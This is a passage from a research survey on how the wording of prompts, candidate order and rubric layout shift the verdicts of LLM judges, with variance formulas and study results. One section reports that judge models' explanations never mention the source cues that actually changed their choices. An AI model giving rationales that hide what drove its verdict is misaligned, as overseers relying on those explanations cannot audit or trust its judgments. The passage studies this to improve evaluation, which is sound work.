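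The loss was therefore largest for coherence, where the wordings look most interchangeable, and it was still larger than the loss for preference after the adjustment for the five-point scale. Differences in meaning may explain some changed verdicts, but probably not most of the effect on coherence.

The pairs also differ in layout and reading difficulty, as well as vocabulary. One relevance instruction opens with the query, while another asks the question first and puts the query near the middle. Reading difficulty differs by as much as 3.7 school grades within a pair. The losses therefore measure the effect of the whole rewrite, including its layout.

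### Crossing prompts, orders and repeated calls

For pairs of texts, the *JudgeSense* difference uses verdicts from only one order of presentation. If a new wording changes the verdict from A to B, one order isn't enough to tell whether the judge now prefers the other text or has become more likely to answer B whichever text has that label.

Feng and colleagues separate the effect of wording from chance and candidate order by giving the judge every pair of texts under every prompt, in both orders, several times each. Their main temperature experiment used 40 pairs, 48 prompts, two orders and four repeats, or 15,360 calls per judge at each temperature. They translate each letter the judge answers with back into the text it referred to, so a verdict is text 1, text 2, a tie or an unusable answer.

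Total disagreement is the probability that two calls give different verdicts when each has a prompt and an order drawn at random. It is the sum of four components:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{call}} + U_{\text{prompt}} + U_{\text{order}} + U_{\text{interaction}}$$

In the definitions below, $P_{ko}$ is the list of verdict probabilities under prompt $k$ and order $o$. $P_k$ is its average over the two orders, $P^o$ is its average over the $K$ prompts, and $\bar p$ is its average over all prompts and orders. The squared norm $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $v$.

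| Component | What it measures | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Call | How often two identical requests get different verdicts | $\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k,o}\left(1-\lVert P_{ko}\rVert^2\right)$ |
| Prompt | How much the choice between the texts varies with the prompt, averaged over orders | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert P_k-\bar p\rVert^2$ |
| Order | How much the choice varies with the order, averaged over prompts | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_o \lVert P^o-\bar p\rVert^2$ |
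| Interaction | How much the effect of order differs from one prompt to another | $\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k,o}\lVert P_{ko}-P_k-P^o+\bar p\rVert^2$ |

The interaction component is the closest to the 2024 hypothesis. If every instruction produced the same lean towards A, the lean would appear in the order component. If some instructions produced a stronger lean than others, the effect of swapping the texts would depend on the instruction, and that difference would appear in the interaction component.

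In the earlier offset model, the separation is cleaner at high temperatures than at low ones. In one example pair, text 1 is slightly better, with a quality term of 0.5. One instruction has no offset, and a second adds 0.8 towards the letter A. The four components are as follows.

| Component | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.441 | 0 |
| Prompt | 0.0001 | 0.125 |
| Order | 0.016 | 0.125 |
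| Interaction | 0.016 | 0.125 |

At a temperature of 1, the second instruction helps text 1 in one order and hurts it slightly more in the other, so the average hardly changes and the prompt component is nearly zero. At a temperature of zero, the judge always picks text 1 under the first instruction and whichever text is labelled A under the second. Averaged over both orders, text 1 wins every verdict under the first instruction and half under the second. The prompt component is no longer near zero, even though the instructions differ only in how strongly they bias the judge towards a letter. A large prompt component at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that the wording changed what the judge values in the texts.

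Feng and colleagues measured these components for several judges at a temperature of 1. The prompt component was 0.018 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.005 for Qwen3.6-27B, and the interaction was 0.017 for Gemma and 0.007 for Qwen. The component for order alone was much larger, at 0.110 for Gemma and 0.047 for Qwen. These judges' lean was mostly the same across prompts, with a smaller part that varied between them. But the six prompts shared the same criterion and differed only in headings and delimiters, so the figures measure the effect of formatting, not rephrasing.

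### Correcting for a small number of calls

Researchers cannot see a judge's probabilities directly, so they estimate them from repeated calls. With few calls, chance alone can make prompts look different. If text 1 has a 50% probability of being chosen under each of two prompts, four calls per prompt might easily produce three verdicts for text 1 with the first prompt and only one with the second. A simple comparison of these counts would treat the gap as a difference between the prompts.

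On average, the simple estimate of the prompt component is too high by

$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

where $R$ is the number of calls for each combination of prompt and order. The error grows with the judge's randomness and shrinks as the number of calls rises. Feng and colleagues remove it by estimating agreement only from pairs of different calls. The simple calculation in effect also compares each call with itself, which always counts as agreement and makes each prompt look more consistent than it is.

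The correction was checked by giving six different names to the same prompt, so the true prompt component was zero. With two calls per combination, the simple estimate for Qwen was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. Corrected estimates can be slightly negative because they scatter on both sides of the true value.

The correction reversed a comparison between two judges. With six prompts and four calls per combination, the formula gives an error of 0.104 times the call component.

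| Judge | Call component | Simple prompt estimate | Error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.191 | 0.0251 | 0.0199 | 0.0052 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.015 | 0.0193 | 0.0016 | 0.0177 |

After correction for noise from individual calls, Gemma's estimated sensitivity to the prompt is more than three times Qwen's. Qwen's seemed higher before correction because about four fifths of its estimate was noise. The reversal is well supported for the 50 pairs tested, but an interval for the difference that allows for a different selection of pairs just includes zero, so Gemma may not be more sensitive in general. The result comes from the formatting prompts, so it doesn't show which judge is more sensitive to rewording.

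The noise can be just as large with real rewordings. In another comparison, with 24 rewordings and two calls per combination, correcting for chance cut Qwen's estimated sensitivity to wording from 0.072 to 0.0065 on one benchmark, so most of the apparent sensitivity was again chance.

### Relating the two measures

For two prompts in one fixed order, the *JudgeSense* difference and the prompt component of Feng and colleagues measure the same thing on different scales. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of verdict $k$ under the two prompts. Two calls agree across prompts with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two calls under the same prompt agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$ or $\sum_k q_k^2$, and repeat agreement is the average of the two. Subtracting gives

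$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

The expected difference is minus half the squared distance between the two verdict distributions. With only two prompts, the average distribution lies halfway between them, so the prompt component is a quarter of the squared distance. Therefore

$$\Delta = -2\,U_{\text{prompt}}$$

Suppose a judge chooses A 80% of the time under one instruction and 60% of the time under another.

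- Agreement across wordings is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.
- Repeat agreement is 0.68 under the first instruction and 0.52 under the second, or 0.60 on average.
- The difference is 0.56 − 0.60 = −0.04.
- The average distribution is 70% A and 30% B. Each instruction is 10 points away from it on both answers, so the prompt component is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and −2 × 0.02 is again −0.04.

A shift of 20 percentage points in the judge's tendency lowers agreement by only 4 points, and a shift of 10 lowers it by 1, because both measures square the shift. For a judge with two answers, an average loss at the 0.02 threshold could come from either a shift of about 14 points on every item or a complete reversal on 2% of items.

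The judge in the example would also fail the 0.90 minimum for repeat agreement, so its loss of 0.04 would not count towards the pooled results.

When a study covers both candidate orders, the simple relation no longer holds for the prompt component alone, because the average difference within each order is minus twice the sum of the prompt component and the interaction. The JudgeSense losses on relevance and preference can therefore reflect changes in preference between texts, in bias towards an answer letter, or both.

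### Lower temperature and greater dependence on the prompt

The squared distance helps explain the earlier result for Qwen, whose calls became more consistent at temperature zero while it depended more on the prompt. Feng and colleagues estimate that the prompt component rose 4.79-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 8.5 reflecting uncertainty from repeated calls.

Lowering a judge's temperature to zero removes the effect of wording on pairs where both wordings favour the same text, and maximises it where they favour different texts. For example, at a temperature of 1, one judge might choose A 80% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, while a second judge chooses A 60% and 40% of the time. For both judges, agreement between wordings minus agreement between repeated runs of the same wording is −0.04. At temperature zero, a judge always gives its more likely answer under each wording.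 The first judge then chooses A under both wordings, so its difference is zero. The second chooses A under one wording and B under the other, so its difference is −1.

For Qwen, the second effect outweighed the first on average. Repeating the calls on the same pairs and prompts gave a 5.5-fold increase. The prompt component also rose by 0.026 to 0.042 in tests with 320 new pairs and 24 new prompts. For Gemma4-31B, it rose less, by 0.014 in the main experiment and 0.007 to 0.011 in the tests with new pairs and prompts.

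The uncorrected estimate did not show this rise in the prompt component. For Qwen it was 0.0546 at both temperatures, because the noise from individual calls fell by as much as the true prompt component rose. Agreement between single calls under different prompts even improved, from 0.57 to 0.71. At temperature zero, fewer verdicts changed overall, but wording caused a larger share of the changes. A majority vote over repeated calls with the same prompt can average out chance, but it can't remove a difference between prompts that recurs on every call.

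The increase appeared in each of four families of rewording, which varied vocabulary, syntax, links between sentences, and the order of clauses. The 12 prompts in the last family contained the same five sentences in different orders, so no synonym could have changed the criterion, although a reader might still give more weight to whichever sentence came last. Feng and colleagues relied on automated checks that the 48 prompts had the same meaning and list human review as future work, so the prompt component may partly reflect real differences in meaning. Those differences seem unlikely to explain the increase, since a prompt's meaning doesn't depend on the temperature.

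The kind of difference the wording makes is less clear. Qwen's order component also rose, from 0.055 to 0.178, so at temperature zero its verdicts depended much more on which text came first. In the offset example, lowering the temperature raised both the order and prompt components, although the instructions differed only in their lean towards a letter. Some of the nearly fivefold increase in Qwen's prompt component could have the same cause.

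### A test with two templates

A smaller study illustrates why the repeat baseline matters. Yagubyan reports that semantically equivalent templates changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, or 5 out of 20. The cases are the ten questions described earlier, each judged by both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. If the cases were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 9% to 49%. Both judges saw the same questions, so the cases aren't independent and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

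Taking the majority of 20 trials reduces the effect of chance but does not eliminate it. Yagubyan did not run a second set of 20 trials on any template to measure the remaining effect, but the study's other results allow a rough estimate. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 20 trials matches the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so two separate sets of 20 would disagree about 6% of the time. On the less stable half of the questions, a majority of 15 trials matched only 90% of the time, which implies disagreement in nearly one case in five. Chance could therefore account for one to perhaps three of the five changes, depending on which ten questions the test included.

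The rest may not be due to phrasing, because the second template included a step-by-step instruction. The second template generally produced less consistent verdicts than the first, and the average absolute change in the share of minority verdicts was 13.4 percentage points. Repeating the first template would have taken another 400 calls and shown how much of that change was ordinary variation.

### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

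*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. A program that looks for an exact string may give no credit to a correct answer in unexpected words. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option instead of checking the answer it writes. If a new prompt changes the form of the answer, the score can fall even though the model can still answer correctly.

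In one study, seven models answered questions from six benchmarks, each under 12 prompt templates, and the answers were scored in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read the written answers and judged whether they matched the correct one, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates was 0.30 with the first method and 0.92 with the second.

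The judge's stable results did not come simply from overlooking real differences. On mathematics problems, where a careful program recognised equivalent expressions, rule-based scores were as stable as the judge's. Human annotators also agreed closely with the judge on a sample of answers.

The human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, some templates produced correct answers and others incorrect ones. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely varied, yet correctness depended on the template for 14% of the sampled questions, so gains on some questions must have offset losses on others. Hua and colleagues show that scoring exaggerated the swings in accuracy, but individual answers were still somewhat sensitive to the prompt.

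*JudgeSense* responds that this work varied the prompt given to the model under test, whereas a study of judges must vary the judge's prompt. Hua and colleagues used essentially the same judging instruction throughout, so their results don't show how a different instruction would affect the judge. Their judge also had the easier task of checking whether a response matched a given correct answer, rather than deciding how coherent a summary was. If using a judge makes a benchmark less sensitive to the wording of the tested model's prompt, the judge's sensitivity to its own prompt matters more.

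The reply is convincing about the question, but it doesn't fully resolve the scoring problem. JudgeSense counts an answer that its program can't read as a disagreement. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers 33% of the time under one member of each pair of instructions and 12% under the other, so much of its apparent loss came from format, not judgment. It also refused to answer about a quarter of the relevance calls, presumably because the passages were medical. The pooled loss excludes this result because the judge's repeat agreement was low, but several other judges gave unreadable answers on relevance between 5% and 10% of the time.

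Coherence had by far the largest loss, even though no judge gave more than 0.8% unreadable answers on it and most gave none. Rigid scoring can't explain why a judge would write a valid 3 under one wording and a valid 4 under another.

The objection applies more strongly to the 2024 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues paraphrased one instruction many times. They read Llama-3 8B's verdicts from the probabilities of the letters A and B, much as Hua and colleagues did when Gemma-2 appeared unstable. A judge that wrote out its verdict might have varied less. But the instability is still real for any judge that takes its verdict from those probabilities.

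### Instability is not yet a directional bias

None of the measures in this section shows which answer a wording favours. The difference is −0.04 whether a judge's probability of choosing A falls from 80% to 60% or rises from 60% to 80%, because squaring the change removes its sign. Instability under rewording is therefore not in itself evidence of a directional bias, even after correction for chance.

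The relevance and preference results in *JudgeSense* show that judges can change some verdicts when the wording changes without leaning much towards A or B overall. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge without a lean would pick A half the time. The median judge picked A on 51.8% of relevance comparisons and 50.4% of preference comparisons, and none picked it on more than 60%. This fits prompt sensitivity without much bias towards A or B, but the rates combine all five instructions for each task. If one instruction pushed a judge towards A and another pushed it towards B, the effects would cancel out.

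Separating the rates by instruction would help, but the benchmark has little data for it. Each item appears under only one pair of instructions, so each pair has 25 items for most tasks and 13 for preference. With a loss of 0.034, a typical judge would change its verdict on about one more relevance item per pair than expected by chance, which is far too few to establish a direction. Combining judges would provide more changes, but it would reveal only a bias in one direction that most of them shared.

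Feng and colleagues' interaction component comes closer, because it shows whether the effect of order varies between prompts. It is also a squared quantity, so it can show that some prompts produce a stronger preference for one letter than others do, but not which prompts or which letter. Identifying those requires returning to the verdicts and comparing how often the judge picks A under each instruction, using the same pairs in both orders and enough repeats to estimate how much the rate varies by chance.

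## Finding which words are responsible

A lean towards A under one wording doesn't show which words caused it. For example, the two templates that Yagubyan compared differ in more than the step-by-step request. One calls the model "an impartial judge" and lists helpfulness, correctness and completeness among the things to compare, while the other asks for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and lists no qualities. If a judge picked A more often under one of them, the role description, the list or the request for reasoning could be the cause.

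### Changing one feature

The remedy is a series of small experiments.

1. Choose one feature, such as whether the instruction ends "Answer A or B" or "Answer B or A", and leave every other word alone.
2. Before running anything, write down which verdict the change should favour.
3. Run both versions on the same few hundred pairs, and run the original a second time.
4. Repeat the comparison with the texts in the other order and with the letters exchanged.
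5. If an effect appears, test it again on new pairs and inside other instructions.

The invented counts below show how a directional effect differs from instability when a judge compares 200 pairs. If mentioning a letter last makes the judge choose it more often, as predicted, "Answer B or A" should produce more A verdicts.

| Compared with the original (invented counts) | Changed from B to A | Changed from A to B | Total changed | Net gain for A |
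|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same instruction again | 9 | 11 | 20 | −2 |
| "Answer B or A" | 34 | 6 | 40 | +28 |
| "Which summary" becomes "Which of the summaries" | 21 | 19 | 40 | +2 |

Each rewording changes 40 verdicts, twice as many as repeating the original does. Only "Answer B or A" changes them mostly in one direction, by 34 to 6. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 trials. The other rewording makes the judge less consistent without favoring either letter.

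A net gain for A still has three possible explanations: the new wording might favour the letter A, the text shown first (normally the one labelled A), or some kind of text that happened to be labelled A more often. Swapping the order and the letters separately distinguishes between them. The next table shows the change each explanation predicts in the share of wins for the longer text in each pair.

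| Place and label of the longer text | If the wording favours the letter A | If it favours the first position | If it favours longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, as A | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| First, as B | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Second, as A | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Second, as B | Falls | Falls | Rises |

The confirmation step matters because most people will test many features. If 20 features have no effect and each is tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The largest of 20 measured effects will also tend to shrink when it is measured again. Trying the change inside other instructions helps because a phrase may affect the verdict only in combination with the words around it.

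Published sets of paraphrases rarely isolate the effect of a single word. Two of the preference instructions in *JudgeSense* come close, since one asks for the "better" response and the other for the "stronger" one. But they also introduce the question differently, and one ends "Answer A or B" while the other ends "Your answer must be A or B". Weng and colleagues did better by separating changes to syntax, vocabulary and exception placement in their safety policies, although each of those categories still includes several kinds of edit.

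### MathComp, a case with known answers

Arithmetic problems are useful for finding cue words because wrong answers are indisputable. *More or Less Wrong* introduces MathComp, a set of 300 comparisons between two people. In one, Person A cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday. Person B also cleans for 8 hours on Monday, but twice as long on Wednesday and half as long on Saturday. The model must say whether Person B's total is less than, more than or equal to Person A's. Both total 28 hours, so the answer is "equal". Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the problems, two reviewers checked the equations, and a program computed the totals.

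Each comparison has 14 prompts, built from seven versions. One version is neutral, with no cue. The other six use "more", "less" or "equal", either in a direct question ("Did Person A spend more...") or in a passing statement ("Person A often spends more..."). Each version appears once with the cue at the start of the prompt and once with it at the end. Six models answered in one word at temperature zero: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

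The study's main measure is a directional error rate. For an answer $y$, it counts how often the model wrongly gave $y$ and divides by the number of opportunities to make that mistake:

$$\text{DirErr}(y) = \frac{\left|\{i : \hat{y}_i = y \text{ and } y_i \neq y\}\right|}{\left|\{i : y_i \neq y\}\right|}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer to comparison $i$ and $y_i$ is the correct one. The correct answer is "more" in 87 of the 300 comparisons, so a model can wrongly answer "more" in the other 213. A model that does so 148 times has a rate of 69.5%.

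GPT-4o-mini gives the clearest picture. These are its rates with the cue at the end of the prompt.

| Cue | Wrongly "more" | Wrongly "less" | Wrongly "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 27.1% | 0% |
| Question with "more" | 81.7% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Statement with "more" | 95.8% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Question with "less" | 13.1% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Statement with "less" | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Question with "equal" | 54.0% | 44.8% | 0% |
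| Statement with "equal" | 36.2% | 70.2% | 2.4% |

When the prompt contained "more" or "less", this model's errors shifted strongly towards that word, while "equal" had almost no effect. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the reverse pattern. When a statement with "equal" opened the prompt, its rate of wrongly answering "equal" rose from 42.7% to 94.7%. Larger models' errors generally shifted less than those of small models, and the word itself usually mattered more than its position in the prompt.

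Without a cue, GPT-4o-mini got only 103 of the 300 comparisons right, about what it would get by guessing among three answers. It had to do several steps of arithmetic with no room to write out the steps, so cues could probably sway its answers as easily as they could sway a judge's verdicts on close pairs.

Sonnet's results also complicate the simple explanation that a word attracts answers to itself. After a statement with "more", it wrongly answered "less" 46.4% of the time, up from 12.2%. After a statement with "less", it wrongly answered "more" 58.2% of the time, up from 45.5%. The paper suggests that assumptions about demographic groups might override the cue, but these figures come from prompts that mention no such group. A simpler explanation is that Sonnet may have taken the example statement as information. If Person A often spends more, it is reasonable, though wrong here, to conclude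 that Person B, whom the required answer describes, probably spends less. Because the statements add a misleading hint, they test something stronger than a change in phrasing.

It is easy to change more than the word being tested. In an additional experiment, the researchers replaced "Person B" with phrases such as "a woman", but they also replaced "Person A" with "a person". GPT-4o-mini's rate of wrongly answering "more" rose from 63.4% to 77.9% with a neutral prompt, but because both phrases changed, the rise can't be attributed to the word "woman". Comparing "a woman" with "a man" changes only one word, and the gap was about 4 percentage points.

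When the models could reason step by step in free text, most directional error rates fell below 30%, although each cue word still biased the answers slightly. Reasoning inside a fixed data format, with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer, helped less. The researchers read those outputs by hand and found that models often did the sum correctly but then phrased the result with the cue word, concluding that Person A spends less when the required answer was that Person B spends more. A judge could similarly give a sound explanation and then the wrong label. Reasoning also helped judges of text in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), where consistency fell widely when the prompt required a verdict without a rationale.

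MathComp tested comparison questions rather than judgments of text quality, and its cue words are also the allowed answers. A judge asked "Which summary is more fluent?" replies A or B, so MathComp's results don't show which letter the word "more" would favor. They are closer to the case of an instruction that names one answer, such as "Is summary A better?"

### Asking for the better text or the worse one

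A next test is to ask a judge which of two summaries, A or B, is better, and then which is worse. A judge that responds only to the texts will swap its answer. If the summaries are equally good, a judge with a lean of 0.8 towards A on the log-odds scale will call A better 69% of the time and also call A worse 69% of the time. This inconsistency reveals the lean without any human ratings.

Hwang and colleagues ran the yes-or-no version of this test on safety judges, but tests in which pairwise quality judges must pick the worse text are hard to find. *JudgeSense* has five preference instructions, all of which are to pick the better text.

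Work on question answering suggests what such a test might find. *FramingQA* (2026) holds the facts fixed and varies whether the question names the correct answer or a wrong one, and whether it is phrased plainly or with a negation. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact. The labels depend only on which option the question names, regardless of what it asserts about that option, which helps separate the effect of a word from the meaning of the sentence.

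*DeFrame* (2026) tested several models and found that negative framing did more harm than positive framing on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in question answering, while positive framing did more harm on a second benchmark. Within each task, the models were fairly consistent in which framing did more harm. A prediction based on another task may therefore get the direction wrong, and a small pilot on the judge's own material is a better basis for predicting it.

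*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a design worth copying for judges that label single texts. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In one example, the neutral question asks whether a contract clause is "Valid" or "Void". Other versions ask "Is this clause valid?", invite the model to agree that it is, ask "don't you agree?", or invite it to disagree. If a model acquiesces, it should answer "yes" more often than it answered "Valid" to the neutral question. A safety judge could receive the same versions, with "safe" and "unsafe" in place of "Valid" and "Void".

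### Telling a judge not to be biased

Many people try to fix position bias by adding a sentence that forbids it. That sentence is also part of the instruction, so it should be tested in the same way as any other phrase.

Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project. Across eight models, judges chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. When the labels were (A) and (B), adding an instruction to "avoid any position biases" raised judges' preference for the second option by over 5 percentage points. The instruction's effect varied with other labels. In one setup where choices had been more balanced, judges given this kind of prompt picked option A only 26.6% of the time.

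This result is striking, but the essay doesn't give the number of comparisons behind it or a margin of error. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two separate samples takes nearly 1,600 comparisons in each, though fewer if the models judge the same pairs under both instructions. The figures also pool several models, so one strongly affected model could account for much of the change.

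Other evidence makes the general point credible even if this number is inaccurate. Similar warnings did not stop Claude-v1 from favoring "Assistant A", or the judges in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* from favoring certain positions in the list of scores. An anti-bias sentence may therefore help, do nothing or make the bias worse, and we can't tell which from its wording.

It is unclear why the anti-bias sentence would backfire. A model might treat it as a warning against favoring the first option and overcorrect, or the sentence might have the same effect as any other change to the prompt. Replacing it with a neutral sentence of the same length, in the same place, would help distinguish these explanations. If "Please read both responses in full" shifted the verdicts equally, the mention of bias would not be the cause.

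In Padolsey's tests, switching between "Response A/B" and "(A)/(B)" could change the preference by 5 to 10 points, and abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced it by 4 to 7 points. Testing a phrase with one set of labels therefore doesn't show what effect it will have in a deployed prompt that uses another.

### The order of a rubric and the names of its scores

Researchers have come closest to testing one feature at a time with judges that give scores, because the parts of a rubric are easy to change separately. Besides the switch to Roman numerals described earlier, Li and colleagues listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, put them in random order, and replaced the numbers with the letters E to A. The table shows how often each change altered a response's score, across 2,780 responses.

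| Judge | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

These figures lack a repeat baseline, and the judges wrote feedback before each score, so small variations could grow as they wrote. Some of the changes are therefore probably due to chance, even at temperature zero. Most changes were also small. When GPT-4o's score changed under the reversed list, it moved by about 1.2 points on average.

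Li and colleagues report that order and labels had little effect on the overall distribution of scores, except for Qwen3-8B. This matches the third row of the invented table, where many scores change but in both directions, better than it matches the second. For most of these judges, the rubric's layout seems to make scores unstable more than it pushes them up or down.

A conventional rubric should not be assumed to be unbiased, since changing the order sometimes improved agreement with human raters. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on the same responses was 0.567 with the standard rubric, 0.584 with the reversed one and 0.595 with a random order. Li and colleagues advise against random order because it tends to hurt accuracy. It did for Qwen3-8B, whose correlation fell from 0.509 to 0.483, but not for GPT-4o.

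*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tests whether a judge favours certain positions in a list of five score options by using ten orderings in which every score appears twice in each position. A judge that responds only to the text should choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. All three received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depended on the model and not on the layout alone.

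The same study found that when one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their average when engagement came first in the list, and 0.25 points below it when engagement came fourth. Across six judges, 58 of 60 tests showed a reliable order effect.

The study also reports that averaging over orderings changed which of four candidates ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from broken ties, since the whole-number scores from a judge with a fixed order often tie and averages of ten scores seldom do.

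Other experiments changed two things at once. Padolsey reports that a text scored 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5 but 3.17 on a scale from A to E. A meant the most sexism, so the letter scale changed the labels and also put the severe end first. Li and colleagues found that a sample answer marked 2 or 3 moved several judges' scores towards that mark, but the researchers had written each sample to deserve its mark. Keeping the sample and changing only the mark would show whether the number or the content caused the shift.

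Score labels may also differ simply because some are more common in ordinary text, the common token bias that Zhao and colleagues described.

### Why a judge's own explanation may miss the cue

Asking the judge why it chose A would take much less work. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether such an explanation would mention a cue that had demonstrably changed the verdict.

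The researchers took 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and added sentences about where each text came from, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written by a human expert in the field." They then swapped the sentences between the texts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both run at temperature zero, chose a winner and gave a brief reason.

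GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was marked as new and the second as old, and in 42 when the marks were swapped. Gemini's count fell from 58 to 42 with the same swap. On stories, the shift was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini, a shift small enough to be chance. Marking one answer as an expert's and the other as of unknown origin shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. These are net changes, so more individual verdicts may have flipped than the figures show.

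None of the explanations mentioned a cue. They gave the winner's clarity, fluency or completeness as the reason. The paper's abstract calls acknowledging a cue rare, but the measured rate was zero in every condition. *The Judge Who Never Admits* also found near-zero rates across models and concluded that an audit relying on written rationales would miss much of the bias caused by claims about a text's source.

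The output format makes it less surprising that the explanations left out the cues. The model had to give its verdict before its reason, so the explanation could only justify a choice already made. A model that reasons first might mention a cue more often. The cues may also have been somewhat relevant, since an answer from 1950 to a factual question could well be out of date. But if a judge had marked an answer down for its age, a faithful explanation would have included that.

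The cues in *The Silent Judge* were plain statements about the candidates' origin or date, rather than differences in the instruction's phrasing. This makes judges' explanations look even less promising as a way to find the responsible words. A judge that doesn't mention a full sentence about an answer's age seems unlikely to report that "choose" led it towards A where "decide" would not have. The model can always find a respectable reason to prefer either of two different texts, and can give that reason whatever caused its choice. Explanations may still suggest hypotheses, but testing them requires changing the prompt.

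### Automating the search

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) use explanations as leads in an automated search for features of responses that mislead a judge. The search works in rounds.

The method starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of these biases, while trying to keep the answer wrong. The judge being tested then picks the better answer and explains its choice. When it picks wrongly, it must explain its reasoning in more depth, and the teacher reads these explanations and proposes new biases. After merging duplicates, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set to display each new candidate. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate is added to the list for the next round.

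In at most four rounds, the search found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven open models. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text exactly. On average, the rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points. Within the same model family, the search found fewer biases in stronger models, with 48 in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19 in the one with 14 billion.

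The rule for accepting a bias is lenient because it counts any increase in errors, however small, without a significance test. The test set has about 620 pairs, so an error rate near 40% has a standard error of roughly 2 points. A rewrite that only reshuffled some verdicts at random would pass nearly half the time.

Length is another concern, because rewriting tends to lengthen the answers. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length, two judges' error rates averaged only 2.2 points above the original rate, compared with about 21 points before the cut. They conclude that length isn't the main cause, because when answers rewritten only to be longer were cut in the same way, the judges' error rate fell below the original. Cutting may also have removed some of the misleading material, but the result still leaves open how much of the effect comes from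 the biases the search named.

A comparable search over instructions would keep the texts fixed and edit the instruction instead. It could use the decision rate in place of known correct answers. It would need some parts that *BIASSCOPE* lacks:

- a check by human readers that each edited instruction asks for the same judgment
- repeated runs of the original instruction, to measure chance
- placebo edits, such as an extra polite phrase, to show how much any change moves the verdicts
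- a threshold that allows for the number of edits tried
- new pairs and new instructions for confirmation

Judges' explanations reveal little, so finding the responsible words requires another source of leads. One option is to generate several hundred paraphrases of the instructions, measure the decision rate under each, and look for words that go along with high or low rates. These words would only be candidates, because paraphrases containing "choose" might also tend to be shorter or to mention B last. Researchers would need to edit that single word to find out which of these differences mattered.

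The number of judge calls seems manageable. Testing 50 edits in each of five instructions, on 300 pairs in both orders, takes 150,000 calls, and running each original instruction twice adds 6,000. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* used about 2.1 million. Having people check the 250 edited instructions would probably take longer, but they could wait until the end and check only the edits that had shown an effect.

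## Reducing the bias

Anyone who runs a judge can reduce its bias towards an answer without knowing which words cause it. Some corrections adjust the judge's probabilities afterwards. Others change the judge's input by swapping the order of the texts, using several instructions or replacing the instruction.

| Correction | What it needs | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Label probabilities and a few calls with blank inputs | A constant lean, if blank inputs reveal it | Leans that differ between pairs |
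| Batch calibration | Label probabilities and a balanced batch of unlabelled pairs | Much of the average lean | Leans that differ between pairs |
| Order averaging | Two calls per pair | A lean towards a letter or position, pair by pair | Effects of wording on which text the judge prefers |
| Instruction search | Tens of thousands of calls, once | Most of the average lean | Leans that differ between pairs, and any change of meaning the search introduces |
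| Averaging over instructions | One call per pair for each instruction | Part of the quirks of single wordings | Biases that all the wordings share |
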